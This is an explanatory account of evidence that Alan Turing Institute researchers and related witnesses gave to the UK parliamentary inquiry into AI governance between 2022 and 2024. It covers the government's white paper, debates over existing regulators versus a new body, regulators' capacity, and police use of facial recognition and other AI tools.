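# The Alan Turing Institute's evidence to the Commons inquiry into the governance of AI (2022–2024)

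## The inquiry, the white paper and who spoke from the Institute

The Alan Turing Institute is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). Between October 2022 and May 2024, a House of Commons select committee held an inquiry into how the country should govern AI. Two researchers with posts at the Institute, David Leslie and Marion Oswald, gave evidence. The committee published no evidence in the Institute's own name, so the record contains their views, not an agreed position of the Institute.

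When the inquiry opened, the government had published only a first outline of its approach to regulating AI. It published a fuller version, a white paper (a formal statement of policy, often a step towards legislation), five months into the inquiry.

### The committee and its inquiry

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that usually scrutinises one government department. This one had eleven members in the summer of 2023: six Conservatives, four Labour MPs and one from the Scottish National Party. Greg Clark, a former Conservative cabinet minister, chaired it. The committee began the inquiry as the Science and Technology Committee and became the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023, after the government set up a department with that title.

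An inquiry of this kind starts with a public call for evidence, which anyone may answer in writing. The committee publishes the submissions it accepts as written evidence, each with a reference number, in this case the letters GAI and four digits. The committee also chooses witnesses to question in person, and Parliament publishes their answers as oral evidence, in a transcript with numbered questions. Members expect to have read a witness's written evidence before the hearing. When Oswald gave a long first answer in May 2023, Greg Clark asked for shorter ones, explaining that "we take as read the evidence that you have submitted" (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

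At the end of an inquiry, the committee agrees a report with recommendations. By convention the government replies in writing, normally within about two months, but it is free to reject the recommendations. A select committee cannot make policy, so its influence rests on publicity and argument.

The inquiry opened on 20 October 2022. In the interim report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), members gave three aims: to examine the effect of AI on different parts of society and the economy, whether and how the UK should regulate AI and its uses, and the government's own proposals. The call for evidence was more specific. As the law firm Lewis Silkin summarised it in *House of Commons Select Committee seeks evidence on AI regulation* (2022), the committee asked, among other things:

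- how the UK should regulate the use of AI, and which body or bodies should provide oversight;
- how far the existing legal framework was fit for purpose, especially where AI helps to make decisions;
- whether the country needed more legislation or better guidance;
- what it could learn from other countries.

In his statement at the inquiry's launch, Greg Clark mentioned concerns about "how the existing regulatory system is suited to a world of AI". The law firm Burges Salmon reproduced the statement in *MPs to examine regulating AI in new inquiry*. The worry was natural because the government had already signalled that it meant to rely on that system.

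Respondents had just over a month to submit evidence before the deadline of 11:59 pm on 25 November 2022, according to the inquiry's web page, UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. Hearings ran from 25 January to 13 December 2023, with 33 witnesses. The committee published its interim report on 31 August 2023, and UK Parliament's list of publications dates the government's reply to 16 November 2023. The committee published its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), on 28 May 2024, with a general election approaching, and the government later replied to that report as well.

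### The Institute's position

The Institute does research, helps to train specialists and tries to inform public debate about AI. A minister, Feryal Clark, described its remit in roughly these terms in a written answer of July 2025, which the website Parallel Parliament reproduces as *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025). The Alan Turing Institute has no regulatory powers and is separate from the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI and was called the AI Safety Institute during the inquiry. In the summary of the committee's final report, "the Institute" means the AI Safety Institute.

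The Alan Turing Institute gets its core funding from the state through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, and further money from universities, companies and charities. The research council is part of UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, which also sent the committee written evidence. Ministers nonetheless treat the Institute as outside government. Lord Vallance, speaking for the government in the House of Lords in September 2025, called it "of course an independent institution". In the same answer, he said that a 2023 review had found a need for significant changes, and that there was a plan to make sure the Institute could deliver AI for government priorities such as defence, climate and healthcare. The Institute is therefore independent, but it receives public money and faces some pressure over how to use it.

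The Institute's researchers also advise the bodies whose work the inquiry was examining. The clearest example is Leslie, who wrote *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety* (2019) for the government as guidance for the public sector. Leslie was the principal co-author of *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), which the Institute published jointly with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. When Leslie appeared before Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in 2025, the introduction mentioned both pieces of guidance.

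Someone who has written guidance with a regulator knows a good deal about what regulators can and cannot do, and few witnesses could claim as much. But a system in which many regulators need help with AI also offers plenty of work to an organisation like the Institute. That interest is no reason to discount what its researchers said, but it is relevant whenever one of them recommends more shared expertise or more guidance, because the Institute might be asked to supply it.

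### From the 2022 policy paper to the white paper

The government first outlined its plans in July 2022, in the policy paper "Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI". The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, then responsible for AI regulation, argued that the existing rules were unclear and inconsistent, with overlaps and gaps, as Computer Weekly's *Parliamentary committee launches inquiry into AI governance* reported. It proposed a light-touch approach in which existing regulators would each apply a common set of principles in their own field. The principles would not have the force of law at first. The paper left most of the detail for a white paper, which the committee was still waiting for when it issued its call for evidence.

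The white paper, "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", appeared on 29 March 2023. By then the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had taken over the work. The government kept the basic idea and filled it in. Regulation would concentrate on "the use of AI rather than the technology itself", so that the same model might face strict treatment in a hospital and very little in a video game. Five principles would guide every regulator:

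- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work reliably and resist attack, and the people responsible should keep checking for risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when an organisation is using AI and, to a degree that suits the risk, how the system reaches its results.
- **Fairness.** AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unlawfully or produce unfair outcomes in markets.
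- **Accountability and governance.** It should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life.
- **Contestability and redress.** People whom an AI decision harms should have a way to challenge it.

The government would not create a new AI regulator or legislate immediately. Existing regulators would interpret the principles and apply them using the powers they already had. Some covered a single sector, such as finance, and others covered a subject that crosses sectors, such as data protection or competition.

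An arrangement like this has an obvious weakness. A dozen regulators could read the same five principles in a dozen ways, and a product that falls between two of them could escape attention altogether. The government's answer was a set of central functions, tasks that it would at first carry out itself in support of the regulators. The interim report gives six:

- monitoring and evaluating how well the whole framework works, including how regulators apply the principles;
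- assessing and monitoring AI risks across the economy;
- scanning the horizon for new developments and analysing gaps, with help from industry;
- supporting testbeds and sandboxes, which are controlled settings where firms can try out new products with a regulator's involvement;
- educating businesses and the public about the framework;
- making sure that UK rules can work alongside those of other countries.

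None of these is a power to make a regulator do anything. The nearest thing to compulsion in the white paper was a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, which the government expected to introduce when parliamentary time allowed. In English law, such a duty requires a public body to consider something properly before it acts, but does not dictate what it decides. The white paper set no date for introducing the duty, and in July 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, told another Commons committee that the government could probably do much of the early work on AI safety without legislation.

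The rest would follow in stages. Within six months the government would issue the principles to regulators with initial guidance, assess whether key regulators could implement them, and publish a "roadmap" for setting up the central functions. Over the following six months it would encourage those regulators to publish guidance for their own fields. A first version of the central functions and a draft register of AI risks across the economy would take a year or more. The government would confirm only then, in an updated roadmap, whether it would keep overseeing the central functions itself or hand them to an independent body, so one of the white paper's most important institutional questions was still open for anyone giving evidence in 2023.

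The government also admitted in the white paper that some regulators had "limited capacity and access to AI expertise", and that this could lead to inconsistent enforcement. It ran a public consultation on the proposals, separate from the committee's inquiry, and was still going through the responses when the committee wrote its interim report.

### Who gave evidence, and in what capacity

The list of written evidence at the back of the interim report has 103 entries, and the Institute is not among them. Many comparable organisations submitted evidence in their own names, including the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that works on AI and data. Queen Mary University of London, where Leslie is also a professor, did too.

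The final report has a longer list, with 112 entries. The nine additions include the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and Ofcom, the communications regulator, but again not the Institute. The two lists show only what the committee published, so a document it received but never published would not appear in either. The numbering has gaps (there is no GAI0003, for instance), and according to a note above each list, the numbers may not be complete.

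Two individual submissions connect the Institute to the inquiry. Leslie's entry (GAI0113) lists two posts: Director of Ethics and Responsible Innovation Research at the Institute, and Professor of Ethics, Technology and Society at Queen Mary. Oswald's entry (GAI0012) gives only a name and the title "Dr".

The record of the hearing on 24 May 2023 does give Oswald's affiliation. The witness list in the committee's transcript describes Oswald as a senior research associate working on safe and ethical AI and an associate professor of law, and names the Alan Turing Institute and Northumbria University. Greg Clark introduced Oswald simply as "of the Alan Turing Institute", then added that Oswald chaired the data ethics committee that advises West Midlands Police and the region's Police and Crime Commissioner. The session was mainly about policing. Oswald shared a panel with Michael Birtwistle of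 the Ada Lovelace Institute, straight after the committee had questioned a Metropolitan Police director about facial recognition. The panel took up 32 of the inquiry's 822 numbered questions. This was the only time the committee heard in person from anyone with an Institute post. It called Oswald for expertise in a particular field, so it would be a mistake to treat the answers as the Institute's view of AI regulation in general.

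The dates of the two written submissions matter because of the white paper, but neither of the committee's lists gives them. The submission numbers are a good clue to the date of Oswald's, which is GAI0012. The Institution of Engineering and Technology dates its submission, *Governance of artificial intelligence inquiry* (2022), GAI0021, to 24 November 2022, and BCS (2022), the professional body for computing, submitted GAI0022 a day later. If the numbers follow the order of arrival, Oswald's arrived before the deadline.

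Leslie's GAI0113 is harder to date, because the committee went on accepting documents well after November 2022. It comes six places after a joint submission from two departments that the government broke up in February 2023, which suggests, but does not prove, that it dates from the winter of 2022–23. Anyone who met the deadline was writing four months before the white paper and could address only the 2022 policy paper. That almost certainly applies to Oswald's submission and probably to Leslie's.

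Views on the white paper therefore have to come from other sources. Oswald's hearing took place eight weeks after its publication. Leslie spoke about it in a Commons committee room on 13 June 2023, but to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence rather than the select committee. Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023) contains the group's proceedings. All-party groups are informal associations of MPs and peers, and the government does not have to respond to them. The two bodies are easy to confuse because Stephen Metcalfe, who co-chaired the group, also sat on the select committee and took the chair when it agreed its final report.

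A House of Lords inquiry is the other likely source of confusion. In the autumn of 2023 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee began to examine large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Institute did take part in this inquiry as an organisation. Jean Innes, then its chief executive, was a witness at the first hearing, on 12 September 2023, and the Alan Turing Institute (2023) sent a written response in its own name that month. Florian Ostmann, its head of AI governance and regulatory innovation, appeared at a later session on a panel with Birtwistle and Katherine Holden of the trade body techUK, both of whom had already given evidence to the Commons inquiry. UK Parliament has published the transcript of that session. The Institute's response to the Lords is good evidence of its corporate view after the white paper, but the Institute wrote it for peers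 who were asking about one type of AI, and the Commons committee did not have it when it agreed its interim report in July.

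## Existing regulators, a central function or a new body

This section takes Leslie's views on who should regulate AI from the all-party group's meeting in June 2023 and the human rights committee's hearing in July 2025, because searches by number, author and title did not find the text of Leslie's written evidence to the committee (GAI0113). The Institute gave its own view in a response to the white paper consultation and summarised that response for the Lords inquiry. Florian Ostmann explained the Institute's view to peers in October 2023.

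### The Institute's case for existing regulators

The Alan Turing Institute supported the government's choice to rely on existing regulators. It told the Lords committee that the white paper built on these regulators' strengths, and that a "principle-based, sectoral approach" was crucial for effective and efficient regulation. It was also pleased that the government had taken up several of its comments on the 2022 policy paper. The government had tied the fairness principle to the Equality Act 2010 and the Human Rights Act 1998, accepted the need for a central function, and given a prominent role to the AI Standards Hub, which the Institute runs with two partners.

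So the white paper that the Institute welcomed was partly based on its own advice. In *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, the Bristol academic Sanchez-Graells counted the Institute among the "think tanks closely linked to the development of the policy" and was unsurprised by its favourable reaction, while the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Statistical Society had been more critical. Two of the Institute's staff, Thomas and Krook, described its work as "shaping the white paper approach" in a blog post of February 2024. The Institute's support is therefore weaker evidence for that approach than an outsider's would be.

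Ostmann made the argument most clearly when Lord Kamall asked whether individual sector regulators would deal with large language models better than a single statutory regulator covering every sector. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that Ostmann thought these were the wrong options to compare and read the white paper as a choice "between existing regulators and setting up something new". The UK already has regulators that cover the whole economy, such as the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), so a person can want oversight across sectors without wanting a new body. Lord Kamall accepted the point.

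Two premises support the preference for existing regulators. One is that much of the law already applies to AI, including language models, even though it was not written with AI in mind. The other is that the risks of AI depend heavily on context, so the bodies that know each context may be best placed to design any new rules the country needs.

Ostmann compared a language model used to write poetry with one used to recommend medical treatment. Language models sometimes produce made-up facts, which do no harm in a poem and may even be welcome, but could injure a patient if they appear in a treatment recommendation. A single standard of accuracy for both uses would be too strict for poetry or too lax for medicine. Deciding how much error is tolerable in a treatment recommendation takes knowledge of the illness, the alternatives and whether a doctor will check the answer. A health regulator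 has that knowledge, or can get it more easily than a general AI regulator could.

The example is a good argument against treating all uses alike. It helps less in tracing where a fault comes from, since both products could use the same underlying model. The Institute's written response to the Lords also complicates the argument, because there the Institute argued that nobody can predict the risk level of every possible use of a foundation model, and that a seemingly low-stakes application may still cause harm, either because someone misuses it or because of how the developer built it. A regulator that waited for high-risk uses to become obvious would miss some of them.

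Others with posts at the Institute also backed existing regulators. Neil Lawrence, a senior AI fellow there and interim chair of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, wrote in June 2023 that the priority should be "empowering our existing regulators" while watching for new problems. He welcomed debate about improving the proposals but warned against "simplistic narratives around existential threats". When the government published its response to the consultation in February 2024, Cosmina Dorobantu, co-director of the Institute's public policy programme, told the Science Media Centre that she welcomed its use of regulators' expertise in their sectors.

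### Why the central function mattered so much

Ostmann's reservation was that many existing rules are technology-neutral, meaning they specify an outcome and leave open how a firm achieves it. Ostmann mentioned the CMA's work on fake customer reviews and the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). A rule against fake reviews applies whether a person or a language model wrote them, so such rules tend to remain applicable as technology changes.

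To enforce its rules, a regulator that sees a bad outcome has to work out what caused it. With a language model, the regulator may need to understand how the technology works and know something about how the developer built it. Ostmann thought that AI in general, and language models in particular, could strain the technology-neutral approach for this reason. This gave the central functions "heightened importance", because they could help regulators understand what models can do and support transparency measures that all regulators could use.

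Ostmann also wanted the centre to keep regulators' readings of the principles consistent, and to map each risk to a regulator that would own it, so that they neither duplicated each other's work nor left gaps. The Alan Turing Institute had made similar points in writing. It feared contradictory guidance, with firms looking for whichever regulatory route offered least resistance, and it recommended three changes to the white paper's approach:

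- a clear plan for the central function, which should be independent enough to judge the framework fairly, have access to expertise and be able to resolve conflicts between regulators;
- sandboxes that involve several regulators at once, since a language model rarely stays within one sector;
- priority for putting the five principles on a statutory footing.

Asking the central function to resolve conflicts is a bigger demand than it may seem, because none of the functions in the white paper could bind a regulator. Sulabh Soral, chief AI officer at the consultancy Deloitte, raised the same problem at the June 2023 meeting of the all-party group. According to the Big Innovation Centre, Soral liked the white paper's approach but passed on the view of Deloitte's regulatory specialists that regulators with different charters and targets would fail to coordinate without a statutory obligation.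 Roger Taylor, an adviser to Accenture, agreed with the white paper's principles but did not think the plan would work, and found it "hopelessly optimistic" to expect generalist civil servants in a ministry to perform the central functions well.

Sanchez-Graells, in *Response to the UK’s March 2023 White Paper*, called the missing institutional detail "a crucial omission", because the government had given the centre crucial tasks without explaining where it would sit, who would fund it or who it would answer to. The two options are closer than Ostmann's opening contrast suggests, because a central function that is independent, expert and able to overrule a regulator would have much in common with a new public body. However, the Institute did not call it one, and did not propose that the centre should regulate companies itself.

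### The rival positions

The trade body techUK agreed with the Institute on most of this. Katherine Holden told the Communications and Digital Committee that decisions on regulation belonged at sector level, because regulators know their own rules and can see how firms in their field use the technology. Holden wanted common guidance on the principles and a common definition of high-risk AI, so that the country's 95 or so regulators did not each write their own. techUK was firmer than the Institute on independence. Its members wanted a central function that was "meaningfully independent of the political cycle" and reported almost directly to Parliament. Holden admitted that this would cost more and take up parliamentary time, but argued that businesses would invest more readily if a change of minister or government could not disrupt the arrangements.

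Even techUK had doubts about foundation models. Its deputy chief executive, Antony Walker, had told the all-party group in June that a "federated approach" was right, but that everybody kept asking whether there should be harder regulation at the centre. He said the white paper was already behind the debate on that question.

The Ada Lovelace Institute started from the same observation about context and was much less confident about where it led. Michael Birtwistle saw many advantages in regulating AI as close as possible to the point of use. But the approach had "pretty high conditions for success": regulators with enough resources and powers, coverage of every area where AI matters, and good coordination. Birtwistle said that the organisation's research strongly indicated that the UK did not meet them. Recruitment and employment had no regulator of their own, and neither did the administration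 of benefits and tax in central government. (Ostmann readily agreed that the approach was demanding.)

The larger objection was that very few regulators have the scope and powers to examine what Birtwistle called "upstream" decisions, which developers make before anyone puts a model to use. Many of a foundation model's risks come from those decisions. Birtwistle wanted a regulatory capability that covered developers, and perhaps the companies that host their models, but the Ada Lovelace Institute had not decided whether it should belong to a new body, the central functions or existing regulators.

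Some respondents wanted a new regulator. The University of Aberdeen (2023), answering the white paper consultation, suggested a central AI authority with the expertise and mandate to oversee AI and apply the principles consistently.

Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank concerned with extreme risks, submitted written evidence to the Commons inquiry with a co-author, Moulange (GAI0071). CLTR summarised the evidence in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*. They recommended a strong wider system of governance around the regulators that could supply expertise and find and close gaps. They also argued that extreme risks might need more regulation that applies across sectors and before harm occurs. If a single failure could be catastrophic, a regulator cannot wait to learn from early cases before tightening its rules. In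 its later response to the white paper, CLTR endorsed a central function for monitoring and evaluation and urged the government to prepare to regulate frontier models, the most capable ones.

Two years later, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie and two co-authors, 2025) made the idea more concrete by proposing a regulator for the most advanced AI development. It would oversee the building of a small number of systems and leave ordinary uses of AI to other bodies.

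### One flawed model in several sectors

Much of this disagreement is about whether rules on the use of AI can control risks that arise in its development. Suppose, for example, that a company abroad trains a foundation model on badly labelled data, so the model underrates people from certain groups. Three British firms then use the model to build a medical device, a tool for assessing loans and a tool for sorting job applications.

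Under the white paper as it stood, the result would depend on the product. Birtwistle told the Communications and Digital Committee that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency could examine the supply chain as far back as the developer, but could insist on a remedy only for medical devices. It could not make the developer change the model for everybody else. The FCA could act against the lender. Ostmann stressed that a firm using someone else's system remains responsible for meeting regulatory expectations, but doubted whether firms could check a system properly if developers did not have to tell them how it was made. No sector regulator would examine the recruitment tool. Rejected applicants could turn to equality and data protection law, but Fran Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute had told the all-party group that both were weakly enforced.

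So the medical device and the loan tool might both improve while the flaw stayed in the model, and the next firm to build on that model would start with the same problem.

techUK's central function could help by noticing that three complaints had one source and by working out which regulator should lead. It would not necessarily be able to order the developer to do anything. Holden thought that many regulators already had sufficient powers over language models, and wanted a thorough review, probably a central one, before anybody gave them more. That caution is reasonable if the powers exist and regulators are slow to use them, but it would not help the applicant whose case falls to no sector regulator.

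Ostmann was more specific, saying that the CMA and the ICO can sometimes regulate developers, but only on their own subjects. The ICO might act, for example, if the flaw involved personal data. Sector regulators can often regulate only users. Ostmann called the result "a patchwork" with potential gaps at the development level, and saw value in "at the very least" transparency or reporting requirements. These would let the lender find out about the bad labels before buying, and regulators would no longer each have to ask the developer the same questions. However, disclosure does not oblige a developer to repair a model, and a customer with few alternatives may buy it anyway.

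The Alan Turing Institute had gone further in its written evidence than Ostmann did at the hearing. It said that the white paper did not address some risks that arise early, such as poor data labelling, and that regulators could do less about such risks if they acted only at deployment. It wanted regulation to cover both the base model and its later adaptation by firms. It also suggested that the law might hold producers of large base models responsible for the models' outputs and effects, which would give those producers a strong reason to fix poor labelling.

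The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposed capability would deal with the flaw most directly, if somebody were given the power to use it. The Aberdeen authority could also do so, but it would need to know a good deal about medicine, lending and recruitment, or rely on the regulators that do. Cross-cutting rules of the kind Whittlestone and Moulange had in mind could apply before any of the three products existed. But their argument was about extreme risks, which probably do not include unfair loan decisions, however serious those are for the people concerned. A regulator for the most advanced development would have a similar limit, because an older or smaller model can also be badly labelled.

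Rules on use can prevent or correct harm in fields where a regulator has the necessary powers, but they cannot be relied on to correct the model itself. Harm can also arise in use even when rules on development have produced a sound model, because the model may end up in a product poorly suited to its purpose. Ostmann pointed out that people can also misuse a system that works exactly as its makers intended. The Institute called sector-specific regulation "a necessary but not sufficient condition of trustworthy AI", which seems right. By the autumn of 2023 the Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute both wanted some obligations on developers, and differed mainly over how much existing regulators could do without such obligations.

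The government moved some way in the same direction. Its February 2024 consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, kept the reliance on existing regulators but accepted that the UK would eventually need binding measures, as PoliticsHome reported. It also included a section on new responsibilities for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems. A day after the response, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) credited ministers with strengthening an approach that had begun as light-touch.

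### Leslie's evidence in 2023 and 2025

Leslie was more critical of the white paper than Ostmann, and for different reasons. Speaking to the all-party group in June 2023, Leslie accepted the five principles but objected that the government had treated them as if they were all alike. Fairness already had a strong basis in the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act, and regulators could use those laws straight away. Safety had many statutes behind it too. Transparency, accountability and redress had no comparable basis, so telling regulators to apply them through existing powers would achieve less. (Leslie drew the line rather sharply, since data protection law does offer some redress.)

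The other objection was about economic power. In the record kept by the Big Innovation Centre, Leslie said that the white paper treated the private sector as "a kind of monolith", although a few large companies control the data, computing power and software on which smaller firms depend. Leslie argued that those companies should face more legal control, and found a precedent in English common law. It has long put special duties on businesses that provide something the public cannot easily do without, such as a duty to serve all customers at reasonable prices. Leslie saw AI as fast becoming critical infrastructure, and suggested that the law might make the producers of large base models legally responsible for what the models generate.

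The Institute repeated that last proposal almost word for word three months later, in its response to the Lords. Leslie's position was therefore closer to the Institute's than a comparison with Ostmann's oral evidence alone would suggest.

Leslie also cited a survey by the Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, in which 62% of respondents said that laws and regulations prohibiting some uses of AI and guiding the rest would make them more comfortable with it. Leslie took this as support for a new regulatory regime centred on AI. The result suggests public support for legislation, but respondents could have chosen that answer without having a view on whether the ICO or a new authority should enforce it.

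In July 2025 Leslie returned to the subject before the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Neither members nor witnesses had been able to correct the committee's transcript, *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025). Asked about gaps in the law, Leslie again named transparency and accountability, and thought them fairly easy to legislate for because a duty to document decisions and answer for them applies to an organisation's practices and need not mention any particular kind of AI. Ravi Naik, a solicitor on the same panel who brings cases about data and AI, disagreed because in Naik's experience accountability was very hard to obtain from a regulator or a court.

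Leslie also asked for a legal requirement to assess risks and impacts before organisations deploy AI, arguing that controlling systems already in use "will never address the root causes" of the harm. The Institute had made a similar argument about early intervention in 2023, but Leslie applied it to human rights and to every kind of AI.

The main change was in how Leslie spoke about existing law. In 2023 Leslie used the Equality Act as an example of law that regulators could build on. In 2025 Leslie described the failure to enforce existing regulation, including data protection, intellectual property and competition law, as "one of the scandals of the last few years". The two statements are compatible, but the later one is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on Ostmann's first premise, because even if existing law applies to AI, it is of limited use to people if nobody enforces it.

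Leslie's position on the choice of regulator differed only slightly from Ostmann's. Leslie was more open to a new body, recommending that the committee consider Lord Holmes's bill to create an AI authority, but did not endorse the authority itself. In the same session Leslie also argued for building common capacity across the existing regulators, perhaps led by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a proposal Ostmann would have had little reason to oppose.

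## Whether regulators have the skills, money and powers

The white paper left most of the work to existing regulators, so it could succeed only if they had the capacity to do it. A regulator needs staff who understand AI and the money to pay them. It needs legal powers to make rules, demand information and act against firms that break the rules. It also needs to coordinate with other regulators whose work covers the same product.

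Meeting a regulator's need for skills, money or powers may do little to meet the other two. A regulator with excellent data scientists cannot examine a model if it has no right to see the developer's documents, and a bigger budget does not settle which of two regulators should act. Ministers can provide money fairly quickly, but new powers usually require legislation, which the government wanted to put off.

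### The Institute's 2022 study

The government had asked the Institute about this problem before writing the white paper. *Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie, Ostmann and three others, 2022) presented research commissioned by the Office for AI, then the government's AI policy unit. A working group of regulators, convened by the ICO, gave feedback throughout.

The researchers interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors, though their published summary does not give the number. They also wanted a survey that could track the readiness of every UK regulator. *Are regulators fit for AI*, an account of the study by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that they found no complete list of regulators existed and had to compile their own. Their list ranged from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which regulates people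 who shoe horses. They piloted the survey alongside the interviews. The results are therefore mostly regulators' views of themselves, and do not measure how well any of them would handle a case.

Regulators of every size reported serious gaps in their ability to regulate AI and to use it in their own work. In its summary of the study, the Alan Turing Institute listed the common obstacles as limited knowledge and skills, too little coordination, problems of leadership and organisational change, and a shortage of resources. Gilbert + Tobin reported that regulators worried most about their organisations' ability to absorb and share knowledge, and largely blamed a lack of strong senior leadership. Hiring a few specialists would not solve this problem. One interviewee complained that people were "talking about the same thing but in different ways".

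The Institute proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub. It would train regulators' staff, build AI tools for them to share, map risks and gaps, and bring regulators together on common problems. Regulators would join voluntarily, with strong incentives to do so, and the hub would have to be useful to small regulators as well as large ones. One model was PEReN, a French centre that provides data scientists to the bodies regulating digital platforms.

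Gilbert + Tobin reported that the regulators unanimously opposed a single AI regulator for the whole economy. The regulators also opposed a coordinating unit inside government, because it might threaten their independence, and favoured an independent research organisation. The Institute's summary called for a politically independent host with recognised expertise in AI and links to researchers at home and abroad. The Institute fits that description very well, so it had an interest in the recommendation. The regulators had an interest too, since a single AI authority would probably take over some of their work. The study is therefore better evidence of the obstacles than of the best remedy.

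Gilbert + Tobin thought the recommendations "modestly incremental" for a problem this deep. A voluntary hub could help regulators share skills and costs and coordinate their work, but it could not give them new legal powers.

The study influenced policy. Thomas and Krook point out in *What does the government's white paper consultation response mean for UK AI* that the government cited it in the white paper. But the government chose to run the central functions itself at first, an arrangement close to the one the regulators had opposed. Ostmann reminded peers in October 2023 that regulators as well as industry had called for independence.

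### Powers, coordination and money

Ostmann told the same hearing that it was easy to forget how much regulators' powers vary. The transcript, the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), records three differences:

- Some regulators can make their own rules and others cannot.
- Some have only limited powers to demand information, although the members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) are "quite well positioned".
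- Some have to go to court to enforce their decisions, which makes swift action difficult.

Birtwistle added that powers vary even within one organisation, since Ofcom is in effect at least half a dozen regulators, each with powers specific to its field. Beyond the five or six digital regulators, he saw "a very long tail" of dozens without comparable powers. He also doubted that the due regard duty would help much, because some regulators had said privately that it might not affect their decisions.

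Ostmann wanted the central function to map risks as a way to prevent two regulators from acting on the same risk, or each assuming that the other was dealing with it. The second problem is probably harder to spot, since a firm has little reason to complain that no one is regulating it.

Regulators had also told the Institute that they found it very difficult to share information with one another, such as the results of an investigation. Ostmann thought legislation could solve this fairly easily.

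Ostmann said that the need for funding "came out very strongly" at a round table the Institute attended with regulators as part of the white paper consultation, but gave no figure. The Institute had been more cautious in its written response to the Lords, which referred to "legitimate decisions to be considered" about funding and capacity, particularly at smaller regulators.

Birtwistle told the Commons committee that the Civil Aviation Authority had annual revenue of £140 million, the Office for Nuclear Regulation £90 million and the Office of Rail and Road £36 million, and suggested that governing AI would need funding on a similar scale. The comparison is rough, because those bodies oversee whole industries and much of the work on AI would fall to regulators that already have budgets. Even so, the £10 million package for regulators that the government announced in February 2024 was less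 than a third of the smallest of these annual figures, and the committee later criticised it. Thomas and Krook welcomed the package as an acknowledgement of the gap but said that regulators would need more.

### Police use of AI

Policing is a hard case for the white paper because many bodies oversee the police but none is clearly in charge of their technology. Oswald discussed policing with the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 24 May 2023. Her written evidence (GAI0012) was not available, so this account relies on the transcript. In it, Katherine Fletcher MP quoted the submission's call for a "context-specific and nuanced approach".

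Many bodies had a formal role in overseeing police technology. Lindsey Chiswick, the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence, told the committee that the force used facial recognition under the common law and various statutes, with guidance from the College of Policing. She listed the ICO, the commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, the police inspectorate and the Mayor of London's policing office among the bodies providing oversight. Birtwistle cited a House of Lords report that identified 30 bodies with some role in police technology. Oswald said that lots of bodies had "fingers in the pie", but that nobody was necessarily in overall charge.

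Police forces had no agreed standards for deciding whether a tool was good enough for a given purpose, so each force decided for itself. Some had experts or could call on independent advisers, but smaller forces might not. There was also no central public record of what forces were using, so outsiders had to rely on local knowledge and freedom of information requests. Companies were promoting products such as weapons detection without any independent check on their claims.

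Oswald used facial recognition to show why skills matter. The National Physical Laboratory had tested the Metropolitan Police's system and found no significant evidence of demographic bias at the recommended setting. The setting determines how alike two faces must be before the software reports a match. At a lower setting, 0.56, the system falsely identified 33 people, 22 of whom were black. Anyone choosing the setting, or deciding whether to stop a person after an alert, needs to understand how the setting affects the results. Birtwistle pointed out that no law clearly required police forces to carry out such tests.

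Oswald's other example was a tool that looks for new members of a criminal gang. It might use intelligence records showing that two people had been on the same street or were linked by a phone number. Such a record may mean nothing, but that ambiguity tends to be lost once the record goes into an analytical tool, and the output may suggest that someone is a gang member. The tool's designers cannot work out how to deal with this from a general principle of transparency. Oswald called the white paper "a good first step" and said that an expert would have to work out what its principles meant for each kind of tool. She also thought that regulating only the use of AI had its limits. For example, the science behind software meant to detect emotions is so dubious that the police might have to rule it out altogether.

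The model Oswald knew best was the West Midlands data ethics committee, which dates from 2019. Its independent volunteers include lawyers, computer scientists and medical experts. They review projects from the first idea through to use by officers, and publish their minutes and papers. When Graham Stringer MP asked for a single recommendation, Oswald proposed a statutory framework with "an independent advisory function" that would review police AI in the same continuous way. She also wanted every force to use the government's algorithmic transparency recording standard, a common format for telling the public about such tools. As the committee's chair, Oswald (2023) wrote to the government about the white paper, adding that reviews should be part of developing or buying a system, and that regulators, public bodies and suppliers should all receive the lessons from them.

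This supports strengthening existing regulators only up to a point. More money and training would help forces test their tools, and would help the ICO and the inspectorate question them. But the ICO would still be concerned mainly with personal data, and extra staff at 30 bodies would not make any of them responsible for judging whether a prediction tool was scientifically sound, so somebody would still have to be given that job.

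The body in charge need not be a new regulator. Birtwistle wanted a dedicated function within the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) to handle much of the oversight of biometrics, such as facial recognition. Oswald asked for an advisory body, whose advice a chief constable could presumably reject. Carol Monaghan MP summarised Chiswick's position as not wanting "layer upon layer" of oversight, and Chiswick asked for something "co-ordinated and streamlined". That is an argument against adding a body with an unclear remit to the existing thirty, but not against putting one body in charge.

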